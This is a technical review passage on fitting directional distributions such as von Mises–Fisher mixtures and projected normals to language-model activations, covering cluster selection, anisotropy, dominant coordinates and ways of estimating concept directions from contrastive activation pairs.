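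The model is wrong for activations. Suppose 10,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions form one smooth Gaussian cloud around zero, with no clusters, and one axis carries 1% of the variance. Cutting the cloud in half across that axis gives two groups, each with R̄² of about 2 × 0.01/π = 0.0064. The log-likelihood rises by about 12 nats per vector, while the BIC penalty for the second cluster is only 1.9 nats per vector. Selection by BIC therefore gives at least two clusters by a wide margin, and the margin grows with more data. An axis with 1% of the variance is modest for activations, so the number of clusters selected by BIC may reflect anisotropy rather than groups.

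On real data, the choice of how many clusters to use can become arbitrary. Rossi and Barbaro clustered 672 regulatory filings by the bank Wells Fargo, using counts of 4,377 words. Spherical k-means with a standard index of cluster separation gave two clusters. A vMF mixture in which each word belongs to only one cluster, scored by AIC, gave three. A mixture with a shared κ and a stricter criterion gave 14. They advise using such criteria to guide exploration, not as proof that a certain number of clusters exists.

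Another approach splits clusters one at a time. Fujita's method starts with two clusters, tries to split each in two with spherical k-means, and keeps the split if BIC improves under a vMF model. On simulated data in three dimensions with ten clusters of 500 points, it found 8.8 clusters on average over 20 runs. The Gaussian version, X-means, found 22.6, probably because a Gaussian that spreads equally in all three dimensions poorly describes points on a surface.

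The directional model clearly performed better here, but the setting was designed to suit it. Results on real measurements were mixed. For images of handwritten digits, with ten classes, the vMF version found 14.5 clusters and X-means found 32. For a set of bacterial proteins with eight classes, the vMF version found 23.9 and X-means found 9.9. In the simulations, the estimates of κ were also only about half the true values. Fujita attributes this to the difficulty of estimating κ in low dimensions. But the formula used is accurate to about 1% at these values, so the program that generated or fitted the data may contain an error.

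### Simulations with known clusters

The largest simulation by Banerjee and colleagues used 5,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, drawn from four clusters of similar size with κ between 267 and 651. The soft mixture estimated every κ to within 0.6%, and each estimated mean direction had a cosine of at least 0.994 with the true one. Yet all the methods, including spherical k-means, sorted the vectors about equally well, with almost perfect results.

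This result follows from the design, because the four mean directions were random and therefore almost perpendicular. Even in the loosest cluster, a vector has a cosine of about 0.25 with its own centre and 0 ± 0.03 with the other centres, so no sensible method would confuse the clusters. Unequal κ matters only for vectors that could plausibly belong to two clusters, like the one in the tight-and-loose example, and this simulation had almost none. The comparison omitted Euclidean k-means because earlier work had found it much worse for text.

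Rossi and Barbaro made the problem harder by setting κ so that even a classifier using the true parameters would get 2.5% or 5% of the vectors wrong. For perpendicular centres in 100 dimensions, this means a κ of 30 to 35, or an R̄ of about 0.3. They generated 100 data sets for each setting, started each algorithm ten times on each data set, and scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groupings agree completely and about 0 if they agree only by chance.

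| True clusters | Vectors | Result with four clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | 1,000 | Spherical k-means and the vMF mixture score the same |
| Equal sizes | 200 | The mixture scores higher |
| Shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ | 1,000 | The mixture scores higher |
| Shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ | 200 | The mixture scores higher, by a larger margin |

The κ values varied by only a few percent before a final adjustment for the separation of the centres, so these simulations mostly test cluster size and sample size. Cluster size should matter less for activations. A cluster with four times the weight of another has an advantage of log 4, or 1.4 nats. With κ = 33, this equals a cosine difference of 0.04, about a third of the standard deviation caused by noise. With κ = 2,730 in 4,096 dimensions, it equals 0.0005, about 3% of the corresponding standard deviation.

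Estimating a separate κ for each cluster can also make the clustering worse. Rossi and Barbaro clustered 475 abstracts of computer science reports, represented by 1,000 words, into four groups and compared these with the four research areas. For each method, they kept the best of 50 starts by that method's own criterion, and repeated this 50 times. The average score was 0.802 for spherical k-means, 0.804 for the mixture with a shared κ, and 0.519 for the mixture with separate κ values. About 0.84 seems to be the highest score achievable in practice, because spherical k-means ends at 0.835 even when it starts from the true research areas.

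A possible reason is that near-duplicates can dominate the likelihood in high dimensions. With d = 1,000, a cluster of two nearly identical abstracts with R̄ = 0.99 adds about 1,960 nats per vector to the log-likelihood, while a loose cluster with R̄ = 0.3 adds about 47. One such pair therefore adds about as much as 80 documents in the loose cluster, so the run with the highest likelihood may be one that uses a cluster for near-duplicates. Activations from prompts built from the same template could easily cause the same problem. Removing near-duplicates or sharing one κ across clusters is a sensible precaution, at least when there are fewer vectors than dimensions.

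Even with separate κ values, the soft mixture clustered the 300 documents from three collections almost perfectly. But when Banerjee and colleagues doubled one collection to 200 documents, the same mixture split that collection in two and merged the other two collections. It separated the collections cleanly only when fitted with four clusters.

The penalty that Rossi and Barbaro add to make mean directions sparse hardly changes these scores. On the computer science abstracts, it raised the average from 0.804 to 0.808. Its main benefit is to make it easier to see which words define a cluster. Individual activation entries generally have no such meaning, and rotating the coordinates would destroy the sparsity, so there is less reason to use the penalty on activations.

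### Clusters with unequal spread

Spherical k-means and the vMF mixture both treat clusters as round. A more flexible mixture would let each cluster spread further in some directions than others, as the Bingham distribution does for axes.

*Model-based clustering for spherical and hyper-spherical data using elliptically symmetric distributions* (Perdikis, Alharbi and Tsagris, 2026) builds such mixtures from two distributions. The elliptically symmetric angular Gaussian (ESAG) is a projected normal distribution whose Gaussian has mean μ and covariance matrix V satisfying Vμ = μ and det V = 1. These conditions are needed because different Gaussians can give the same distribution of directions. The other distribution replaces the Gaussian with a Cauchy distribution, which produces more outlying points.

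The simulations on the ordinary sphere used 200 points from two elongated clusters whose centres were 45° apart, with 50 data sets per setting. The algorithm chose the number of clusters using a version of BIC that also penalises ambiguous memberships. On ESAG data, the ESAG mixture had median adjusted Rand scores between about 0.9 and 1, depending on how the clusters were oriented, and the Cauchy mixture did about as well. On Cauchy data, the ESAG mixture did worse than the Cauchy mixture. When both clusters were very spread out, neither mixture found the right number of clusters in most data sets.

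These simulations didn't include a vMF mixture, so they don't measure the gain from dropping the assumption of equal spread in all directions. The only other model tested was a mixture of Kent distributions, which are also elliptical and performed almost the same as ESAG.

The larger obstacle is the number of parameters. In 4,096 dimensions, each cluster's covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct entries. Even in ten dimensions, Perdikis and colleagues found fitting too slow, so they projected the data onto an ordinary sphere, defined by the overall mean direction and the two directions of greatest variation around it, and clustered the projections. This works only if the clusters differ along those directions. In activations, the directions of greatest variation may reflect text length or position and have little to do with the groups of interest.

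One application clustered chemical measurements of 6,497 red and white wines, scaled to unit length. A mixture of round clusters gave 13 clusters in the original data but two after projection onto the ordinary sphere, with an adjusted Rand score of 0.476 against the true colours. The elliptical mixtures also gave two clusters after projection, with scores of 0.546 (Cauchy) and 0.700 (ESAG). Elliptical clusters therefore matched the colours better, but the drop from 13 clusters to two came from the projection, since it also occurred with round clusters.

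## Fits of directional distributions to language-model activations

Finding out which distribution suits activations requires real activations, because simulated data follow whatever distribution the researcher chose. Mudarisov and colleagues fitted five distributions to the final residual-stream vectors of six language models and tested them on held-out texts. A single vMF distribution did badly, while a projected normal, which allows unequal spread in different directions, usually did best.

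### The prediction task

For each model, they took 1,024 passages of 256 tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and recorded the residual-stream vector at the last token of each passage after every layer. The vector after the last layer, before the model's final normalisation, is the passage's final state.

At an intermediate layer, the current vector may have a higher cosine with the final states of other passages than with its own passage's final state. The paper calls these other final states competitors. If 51 of the other 1,023 final states are competitors, the competitor fraction is 5%. The fraction generally falls with depth and is zero at the last layer, where the current vector is the final state.

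The competitor fraction depends on how the other final states are distributed, so it can be used to test the fitted distributions. Mudarisov and colleagues drew 256 artificial final states from each fitted distribution, substituted them for the real alternatives and recomputed the fraction at every layer. They averaged the results over eight draws.

The error is the mean absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the predicted and actual fractions, taken over all layers except the last. Before taking logarithms, the fractions are averaged over passages and 0.001 is added to each. An error of 0.3 therefore means the prediction is typically wrong by a factor of two.

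The 1,024 passages came from only 333 to 361 documents, depending on the model. Passages from one document resemble each other, so the study assigned whole documents to training, validation and test sets of about 60%, 20% and 20%. It chose each distribution's complexity on the validation set, refitted on the training and validation sets together, and scored the result on the test set. The fits used only final states, not the intermediate vectors or the competitor fractions.

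### The five distributions

The uniform sphere makes all directions equally likely. The spherical cap is uniform over directions within a certain angle of the mean direction. The single vMF uses the usual approximation for κ. For the vMF mixture, the study grouped the final states by spherical k-means and gave all clusters the same κ.

The fifth distribution is a projected normal, which the study built in four steps:

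1. Average the unit vectors to get ū, and compute their covariance matrix.
2. Keep the k principal axes v₁, …, v_k with the largest variances λ₁, …, λ_k, and replace the variances along all other axes by their average, σ².
3. Draw a Gaussian vector z = ū + Σ √(λⱼ − σ²) aⱼ vⱼ + σε, where the aⱼ and the entries of ε are independent standard normal numbers.
4. Divide z by its norm.

The term σε adds variance σ² along every axis, so step 3 subtracts σ² from each λⱼ to avoid counting it twice.

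This distribution can spread by different amounts along different axes, whereas a vMF spreads equally in every direction around its mean. For example, suppose a three-dimensional Gaussian has mean (2, 0, 0) and standard deviations of 1 along the second axis and 0.1 along the third. The resulting directions spread about 27° from the mean along the second axis and 3° along the third.

The final rescaling usually changes little in high dimensions. The data vectors have length one, so the squared length of their mean, ‖ū‖², and their total variance add up to one. This sum is also the expected squared length of z. If the variance is spread over many axes, nearly every z already has a length close to one. The lengths vary more if a few axes dominate, and the rescaled vectors then no longer have quite the same mean and covariance as the data.

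With k = 16 in 4,096 dimensions, this model needs about 70,000 numbers, compared with more than eight million for a full covariance matrix. It uses an ordinary average and principal component analysis of unit vectors. The only directional steps are the normalisations at the beginning and the end.

All five models draw norms from the real final states, independently of direction.

### Results for cosine similarity

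The last column gives the error when the alternatives are real final states from the training documents. This error is a reference for how well one sample of texts predicts another.

| Model | Uniform sphere | Cap | Single vMF | vMF mixture | Projected normal | Real final states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.537 | 0.379 | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.278 | 0.365 | 0.429 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.101 |
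| Gemma-7B | 1.910 | 0.266 | 0.348 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.657 | 0.573 | 0.642 | 0.186 | 0.139 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.156 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.035 |

The single vMF's errors range from 0.077 to 0.642 (factors of about 1.2 to 4.4), and the projected normal's range from 0.022 to 0.139 (factors of about 1.05 to 1.4). The projected normal has the lowest error of the five in every model except Gemma-7B, but its lead over the mixture is sometimes tiny. When Mudarisov and colleagues resampled the test documents, the projected normal was clearly better than the mixture for Gemma-2B and both Qwen models, but neither was clearly better for the other three models.

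For Gemma-2B, the projected normal even performed better than the real final states, which can happen because a fitted distribution smooths out some of the accidents of a finite sample. For Llama-3-8B, neither of the two best fitted distributions came close to the real final states, so both miss something about those states that matters for this task.

The cap and the single vMF have similar errors because both put nearly every point at about the same angle from the mean direction. The uniform cap does this because, in thousands of dimensions, almost all the area of a cap narrower than a hemisphere lies near its edge.

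### Why one vMF distribution fails

Whether an alternative u competes depends only on its cosine x·u with the current direction x. Over all alternatives, this cosine has mean x·ū and variance xᵀΣx, where ū and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the unit vectors. A uniform distribution on the sphere matches neither. A single vMF distribution matches the mean but spreads the variance equally over thousands of directions, so its variance along x is far too small if the real spread is concentrated near x.

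Suppose the final states have R̄² = 0.6 in 4,096 dimensions, and the current vector x has a cosine of 0.35 with its own final state and an average cosine of 0.30 with the alternatives. Under a vMF distribution, the cosines with the alternatives have a standard deviation of about 0.009. The cosine with its own final state is more than five standard deviations above that average, so almost no alternative has a higher one. Now suppose the same total variance lies in only 50 dimensions, and that the part of x perpendicular to the mean direction lies in them too. The standard deviation is then about 0.08, and 27% of the alternatives have a higher cosine with x than its own final state does.

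With so little spread, the vMF model usually predicts that either none of the alternatives compete or all of them do, depending on whether the own final state has a higher or lower cosine than the average alternative.

The vMF distribution also has only one peak. In all six models, final states with the same most likely next token lie closer together, on average, than those with different ones. This suggests some local grouping but does not show that the groups are separate.

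The single vMF did worse than the uniform sphere only on Llama-3-8B. This can happen if the current vector is nearly perpendicular to the mean direction. Both models then predict an average cosine near zero, but the sphere's variance is larger (1/d compared with about (1 − R̄²)/d for the vMF) and so closer to the real spread. The difference between the models is small (0.138 against 0.156), and the paper gives no uncertainty for it, so it seems safer to call the result a tie.

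Normalised Gaussian vectors do not exactly follow a vMF distribution, but the two distributions are nearly the same in high dimensions if the Gaussian has equal spread in all directions, so normalisation itself is not the problem. For the same R̄, the variance of the cosine to the mean direction is about (1 − R̄²)²/(d(1 + R̄²)) for the vMF and (1 − R̄²)²(1 − R̄²/2)/d for the normalised Gaussian. The standard deviations differ by at most about 6%.

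*Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026) adds isotropic Gaussian noise to an activation, passes it through LayerNorm and approximates the result by a vMF distribution, after comparing the angles at the dimensions of GPT-2 and a small vision transformer. The vMF is a reasonable model of artificial noise around one activation, but this does not show that it fits a collection of activations from different texts.

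### What the mixture's success means

The mixture's low errors on this task give little reason to believe that final states form distinct clusters, since the projected normal did as well or better without any clusters. The covariance of a mixture of C vMF distributions with one κ combines the spread of the centres, which fills at most C − 1 dimensions, with a spread around each centre that is nearly equal in all directions. The projected normal's covariance has the same form, with k special axes and equal spread along the rest. A mixture with enough centres can therefore approximate a single smooth, elongated cloud.

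The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the mixture. The study did not use the EM algorithm or try a separate κ for each cluster. It first tried 2 to 32 clusters, then up to 64, and several models were still improving at 64. With 64 clusters and about 820 passages in the final fit, clusters average about 13 members. If a cluster's true average vector has length 0.8, 13 members will typically give an R̄ of about 0.82 and a κ about 11% too high, and k-means increases this bias by grouping members that lie close together. More clusters might still have helped, but they would have required more passages.

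The projected normal also reached the upper limit of its search range once, for Qwen2.5-7B, where k = 512 performed best on the validation set. A training set of about 614 passages has at most 613 principal axes with any variance, so the fitted distribution kept most of the detail in its sample, including some noise.

Mudarisov and colleagues chose the number of clusters or axes by a separate measure of fit, which compared real and artificial final states on four distributions: pairwise cosines, pairwise Euclidean distances, distances to the nearest neighbour and cosines to the mean direction. In three of the six models, the directional distribution that fitted the test set best by this measure did not predict competitor fractions best. For Gemma-2B, the 64-cluster mixture fitted best, but its prediction error was more than twice the projected normal's. Researchers who need a model of activations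 should therefore test it on the quantity of interest.

### Results for Euclidean distance

Under Euclidean distance, the distribution with the lowest error varied by model. It was the projected normal for Gemma-2B, the single vMF for Gemma-7B and the mixture for Mistral-7B. The other three models had ties.

For five of the models, the choice hardly mattered. Every distribution except the uniform sphere had an error of at most 0.050, a factor of 1.12. The reason lies in the norms. Let the current vector have norm r, its own final state norm t and an alternative norm s, with cosines c and c′ to the current vector. The alternative is closer if

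s² − 2rs c′ < t² − 2rt c.

When r is small, the condition is s < t, so only shorter final states compete, whatever their directions. All five models use the real norms and therefore reproduce this correctly. In the same five language models, hundreds of the 1,023 alternatives remain competitors through much of the network.

Gemma-7B behaves differently, with fewer competitors from an earlier layer. The errors range from 0.299 for the single vMF to 0.490 for the uniform sphere, with 0.420 for the projected normal. Real final states, which keep each norm paired with its direction, have an error of only 0.053. The fitted models draw norm and direction independently, which may well be why their errors are larger.

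### How far the evidence goes

Of the studies discussed here, this one most directly compares directional distributions on language-model activations. But it covers only the last layer and the last token of each passage, whereas researchers often extract and steer directions in middle layers. It also scores one average per layer and does not compare likelihoods, so it cannot show that the projected normal gives accurate probabilities for individual vectors.

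The comparison is also hard for others to check. Mudarisov and colleagues released no code, activations, fitted models or random seeds, and they list their method of sampling from the projected normal among the details still to be resolved. Such details could affect the small gaps between the mixture and the projected normal, but they seem unlikely to account for the large gap between the single vMF and the two best models.

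The vMF's failure does not affect the mean direction, because the single vMF and the projected normal both start from the same average, ū.

### A shared direction and uneven spread

Anisotropy can mean that all vectors share a component, or that they spread unequally around it. A vMF distribution can represent only the first. Many measurements of anisotropy do not separate the two.

The best-known early measurements are from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). Ethayarajh sampled random words from different sentences and averaged the cosines between their vectors in three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone.

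The cone is wider than its name suggests. An average cosine of 0.6 between vectors corresponds to a mean resultant length R of about 0.77, which in high dimensions puts a typical vector 39° from the mean direction and 53° from another vector. A round cloud of points centered away from the origin can give the same average, so a high average cosine is not evidence against a vMF model.

Detecting unequal spread requires removing the shared component first. *Readable, Faithful, Used* centred its vectors for 169 demographic groups and found that the first three principal components held 31%, 20% and 12% of the remaining variance. The squares of these three shares alone add up to 0.15, so the effective dimension, which is the reciprocal of that sum taken over all components, is below 7. If the spread had been equal over thousands of dimensions, the largest component would have held less than 1%.

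*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise finds fewer than 20 effective dimensions in the part of the residual stream that the output layer reads. It also finds that the residual stream varies mainly in direction, not in length. Both studies used prompts of a restricted kind, which vary in fewer ways than ordinary web text and so probably lower the number of dimensions.

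The spread of the cosines can also reveal the problem without centring. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten unrelated sentences in Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The averaged outputs had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.453 with a standard deviation of 0.328. A vMF distribution with that mean would give a standard deviation of only about 0.04 even in 300 dimensions. The running states at the end of the sentences had a mean cosine of 0.9999, so the same model can look moderately or almost totally anisotropic depending on which vectors are compared.

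Some researchers summarise anisotropy with a fitted κ. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) uses both R̄ and κ to measure how similar the token vectors in a text are. Within one model, κ gives no information beyond R̄. κ also depends on the dimension, so comparing it between models of different width is misleading.

### A few very large coordinates

Part of the anisotropy comes from a few coordinates (entries of the activation vector) that are much larger than the rest. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* averaged the activations for each token type and looked for coordinates whose typical size in some layer was more than 15 times the median.

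| Model | Entries per vector | Dominant coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 14 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 5,120 | 53 |

A few large coordinates can determine most cosines. If 14 of 4,096 entries are 15 times as large as the others, they contribute 14 × 225 = 3,150 units of squared length and the other 4,082 entries contribute one unit each, so the 14 entries hold 44% of the total. If those 14 entries take the same values for every token, two otherwise unrelated vectors have a cosine of 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.75 for GPT-2's ten coordinates.

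The paper describes these coordinates as nearly constant whatever the input. If so, they mainly add to the shared component, and a vMF model can account for them. If they vary with the text, they produce unequal spread along a few axes, which a vMF model can't represent.

Some large coordinates vary with the input. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) examined individual coordinates in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model with two billion parameters. One coordinate was largest on numbers, operators and variables in mathematics questions, but showed no such pattern in biology questions. Another responded to terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation".

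The models use their large coordinates, so deleting them, though a simple way to make activations rounder, can reduce accuracy. Roh and colleagues set one coordinate at a time to zero throughout the network and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Removing the coordinate whose loss did the most damage in each subject reduced average accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen-3-8B and from 56.5% to 42.0% in the Gemma model. These figures overstate the effect somewhat, because the study picked the worst of thousands of coordinates using only 50 questions per subject, but the 51-point fall in Qwen-3-8B is far too large for that to explain.

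Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied last-layer coordinates that take extreme values for at least half of all inputs. They found 12 in Llama-3-8B and 28 in Mistral-7B, out of 4,096 each. Setting these coordinates to zero lowered next-word accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama and from 46.6% to 41.9% in Mistral. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In five of the eight models tested, the extreme coordinates raised the probability of common tokens such as "the" and "in" almost regardless of context, and the other coordinates had to outweigh them when a rarer word fitted better.

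Unlike massive activations, these coordinates are large on most tokens, so leaving out the first token does not remove them. Macocco and colleagues measured the vectors that enter the output layer, whereas Mudarisov and colleagues measured vectors before the final normalisation. The learned gains in that normalisation can enlarge some coordinates, so the lists for Llama and Mistral may not be exactly the same for both sets of vectors.

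*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that concentrating variation in a few directions could help a network generalise. If so, this unequal spread would be a lasting property of activations, and a statistical model should describe it rather than try to remove it.

### Do token embeddings form a vMF mixture?

A token embedding is the vector that a model looks up for a token before the first layer. In *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) propose that the token embeddings in a vocabulary follow a vMF mixture, with one component for each group of related meanings, such as animals. They call this their central hypothesis but do not test it.

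Their method improves on Textual Inversion, which adds a new subject, such as a user's own dog, to an image generator by learning one new token embedding from a few pictures. Textual Inversion often produces embeddings with norms above 20, compared with about 0.4 for the existing vocabulary, and the images then tend not to reflect the rest of the prompt. The new method fixes the norm at the vocabulary's average and learns only the direction v. It also adds a term −κ μ·v to the training loss, where μ is the direction of an ordinary word for the subject, such as "dog". This term is the negative logarithm of a vMF density, up to a constant.

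The evidence about the vocabulary consists of lists of nearest neighbours for three words. The closest tokens to "apple" by cosine similarity are "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg". The closest by Euclidean distance are an invisible formatting character and fragments such as "altrin". This is good evidence that direction reflects meaning better than Euclidean distance does in this vocabulary. The lists do not show whether the directions form clusters, or whether those clusters are round, because words with related meanings would also be neighbours in one continuous, elongated cloud.

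The method's success does not test the hypothesis either, because the method uses a single vMF distribution around one chosen word, not a mixture fitted to the vocabulary. On the unit sphere, −κ μ·v equals (κ/2)‖v − μ‖² minus a constant, so training with an ordinary squared-distance penalty would be identical.

Kim and colleagues searched over possible settings and chose a κ of 0.0001, which is too small to describe a cluster of words. If κ is treated as a concentration, this value makes the density at μ only 1.0002 times the density at the opposite pole. In 768 dimensions, a cluster with an R̄ of 0.5 would have a κ of about 512. In practice, κ sets the strength of a penalty, and such a small value can still affect training because the rest of the loss is an average prediction error, not a full log-likelihood.

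Increasing that strength improves prompt-following but reduces similarity to the subject. Without the penalty, the scores were 0.507 for subject similarity and 0.436 for prompt-following. At the chosen κ they were 0.450 and 0.522, and at five times that value they were 0.278 and 0.688. A stronger pull towards "dog" makes the new embedding behave more like an ordinary word and less like the user's particular dog.

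*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reviews evidence that language models' token embeddings spread almost equally around their own centre, and that most of their anisotropy is a common shift away from the origin. It also cites work that traces this shift to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Once normalised, an evenly spread cloud with a common shift is close to a single vMF distribution. But an overall measure of spread might not distinguish such a cloud from many small, evenly scattered clusters, and image generators may use a different kind of text encoder.

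A proper test would fit vMF mixtures to part of a vocabulary and compare their likelihood on the remaining tokens with that of a single vMF and a projected normal. The comparison with the projected normal is the important one, because a mixture can fit better than a single vMF just by approximating unequal spread.

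## Estimating concept directions from activation differences

To find the direction of a concept such as honesty, researchers usually work with differences between activations, because subtraction removes whatever two activations share.

### Contrastive pairs

A contrastive pair is two prompts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. For example, one question in a data set on impatience offers the model a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week, labelled A and B. The researcher makes two copies of the question, adds the letter of the impatient answer to one and the letter of the patient answer to the other, and records the activation at the added letter in each. The activation difference for pair i is dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻, where aᵢ⁺ comes from the copy with the impatient answer and aᵢ⁻ from the copy with the patient one.

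The most common steering method, Contrastive Activation Addition, uses the average of these differences over many pairs as its steering vector.

### Three estimates of one direction

Three calculations on the same pairs could each pass for "the concept direction":

- The raw mean difference is the average of the dᵢ, rescaled to length one. It points from the mean of the activations without the concept to the mean of those with it.
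- The normalised pair average scales each dᵢ to length one before averaging, so it is the mean direction of the differences.
- The difference of mean directions scales every activation to length one, finds the mean direction of each group, and subtracts one from the other.

Two pairs of activations in the plane are enough to distinguish them. In one pair, the activation is (4, 3) with the concept and (4, 0) without it, so the difference is (0, 3). In the other, it is (12, 0) with the concept and (3, 0) without it, so the difference is (9, 0).

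The raw differences sum to (9, 3), which points 18° above the horizontal axis. Scaling each difference to length one changes the sum to (1, 1), which points to 45°. The activations with the concept have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), so their mean direction is (0.949, 0.316). The activations without it both have direction (1, 0). Subtracting (1, 0) from (0.949, 0.316) gives the difference of mean directions, (−0.051, 0.316), which points to 99°.

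| Estimate | Angle in the example | Depends on the pairing? | Depends on the origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean difference | 18° | No | No |
| Normalised pair average | 45° | Yes | No |
| Difference of mean directions | 99° | No | Yes |

The raw mean difference gives the difference (9, 0) three times the weight of (0, 3). The difference of mean directions ignores growth in length, so the change from (3, 0) to (12, 0) contributes nothing to it. Only the normalised pair average depends on how the activations are paired. Swapping the two activations without the concept moves that estimate from 45° to 36° and leaves the others unchanged.

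The raw mean difference and the normalised pair average are much closer in realistic samples if the norms of the differences are independent of their directions. With 250 pairs, an R̄ of 0.5 and norms whose standard deviation is a fifth of their mean, the angle between the two estimates would be about 1°.

The difference of mean directions can stay further from the raw mean difference. If all activations share a large component, scaling them to length one removes nearly all of the concept difference along that component. A raw mean difference with a cosine of 0.3 to the shared direction would therefore be about 17° from the difference of mean directions, however many pairs there are. The difference of mean directions makes sense for studying the input a later layer receives after RMSNorm. The raw mean difference or the normalised pair average is a more natural choice for a vector that researchers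 will add to the residual stream.

### A von Mises–Fisher model of differences

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, derive a concept direction from a vMF model. They assume that a linear map Ψ takes activation differences into an idealised space, where the differences, scaled to length one, follow a vMF distribution whose mean direction is the concept. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the normalised sum in that space, and mapping it back gives

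Ψ⁻¹ Σ Ψdᵢ/‖Ψdᵢ‖ = Σ dᵢ/‖Ψdᵢ‖,

up to its length. They call the method SAND (Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences).

For any map Ψ, SAND's estimate is a weighted sum of the activation differences, because Ψ cancels everywhere except in the weights. When Ψ is the identity, the estimate is exactly the normalised pair average. The concentration κ does not affect the estimate, so the vMF model justifies using a normalised average but does not change how it is computed.

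Nguyen and Leng compared methods for estimating a truthfulness direction from six question-and-answer examples and a utility direction from 20 to 1,000 pairs of scenarios. In Llama 2 chat models, the directions from two versions of SAND and the raw mean difference were much closer to one another than to the first principal component, especially from the middle layers on. Nguyen and Leng suggest that anisotropy explains why SAND and the raw mean difference are so similar. A more direct explanation is that the norms of the differences vary too little, or too independently of direction, for the weights to matter.

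When the directions were used to choose answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, SAND raised average accuracy over three model sizes from 60.7% to 62.3%. On five other question-answering benchmarks, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 5 percentage points. These gains do not show that normalising helps, because SAND was compared with principal component analysis rather than with the raw mean difference.

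In a steering test, SAND moved Llama 2 7B from "king" towards "queen" and "King" as intended, while the principal components moved it the opposite way. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, which could explain both reversals, but not why the French-to-Spanish component also pushed the model towards capital letters.

### An inner product that changes the angles

The other Ψ that Nguyen and Leng tried comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), who examined which angles between concept directions are meaningful.

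A language model scores each possible next token y by the dot product of its final activation λ with a vector γ(y) for that token, and converts the scores (logits) into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out why this leaves the geometry undetermined. Take any invertible matrix A and fixed vector γ₀, replace λ with A⁻ᵀλ and replace γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀). The new score is

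λ·γ(y) − λ·γ₀.

The last term is the same for every token, so the probabilities stay the same, but the angles between directions change. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. If we triple the second coordinate of every activation and divide the second coordinate of every token vector by three, the model's outputs are identical but the cosine becomes 0.32.

Park and colleagues resolve this by requiring that concepts which can vary independently, such as male/female and English/French, be perpendicular. Their concrete proposal measures activation differences with the inner product

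⟨λ, λ′⟩ = λᵀ Cov(γ) λ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors over the vocabulary. This quantity is the covariance, over tokens, between the changes in logits that the two directions cause. The corresponding cosine is therefore a correlation: it is near 1 if both directions raise and lower the same tokens, and 0 if their effects on tokens are uncorrelated. This interpretation holds at the last layer. Activations in earlier layers go through more computation before they affect any token, so there the inner product is only a convention.

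Linear maps commute with averaging, so the raw mean difference represents the same change to the model in any coordinates. R̄ and the normalised pair average involve lengths, so they depend on the inner product. The choice of inner product may have little effect in practice. Nguyen and Leng found that most singular values of the centred token matrix lay in a narrow range in Llama 2 7B and 13B, so the map stretches most directions by similar amounts. The two versions of SAND nearly coincided.

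The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is several hypotheses, which differ in which changes of coordinates are considered harmless. A reported cosine between two concepts depends on the same choice.

### Directions from classifiers

TCAV takes its concept vector from a linear classifier instead of a difference of means. The two vectors can point in quite different directions, because the classifier's vector also depends on the noise in the activations.

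Suppose the concept moves the average activation by (1, 0), and within each group both coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, multiplies the difference in means by the inverse covariance matrix, which gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8). This is 39° from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. It separates the groups better than the difference in means does, with the group means 1.67 standard deviations apart instead of 1, because subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first.

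In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this divergence in image classifiers. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so they could measure the difference between each image's activations with and without the concept. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, the difference of means had a higher average cosine with these paired differences than the weights of a support vector machine did, but the support vector machine separated the groups better.

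The measure favours the difference of means, because no vector has a higher average cosine with a set of differences than their mean direction. A test with synthetic birds provides more convincing evidence. Each class had one defining part, so the networks had to rely on it. The TCAV score showed complete reliance in all three networks tested when it used the difference of means, but only in ResNet18 when it used classifier weights.

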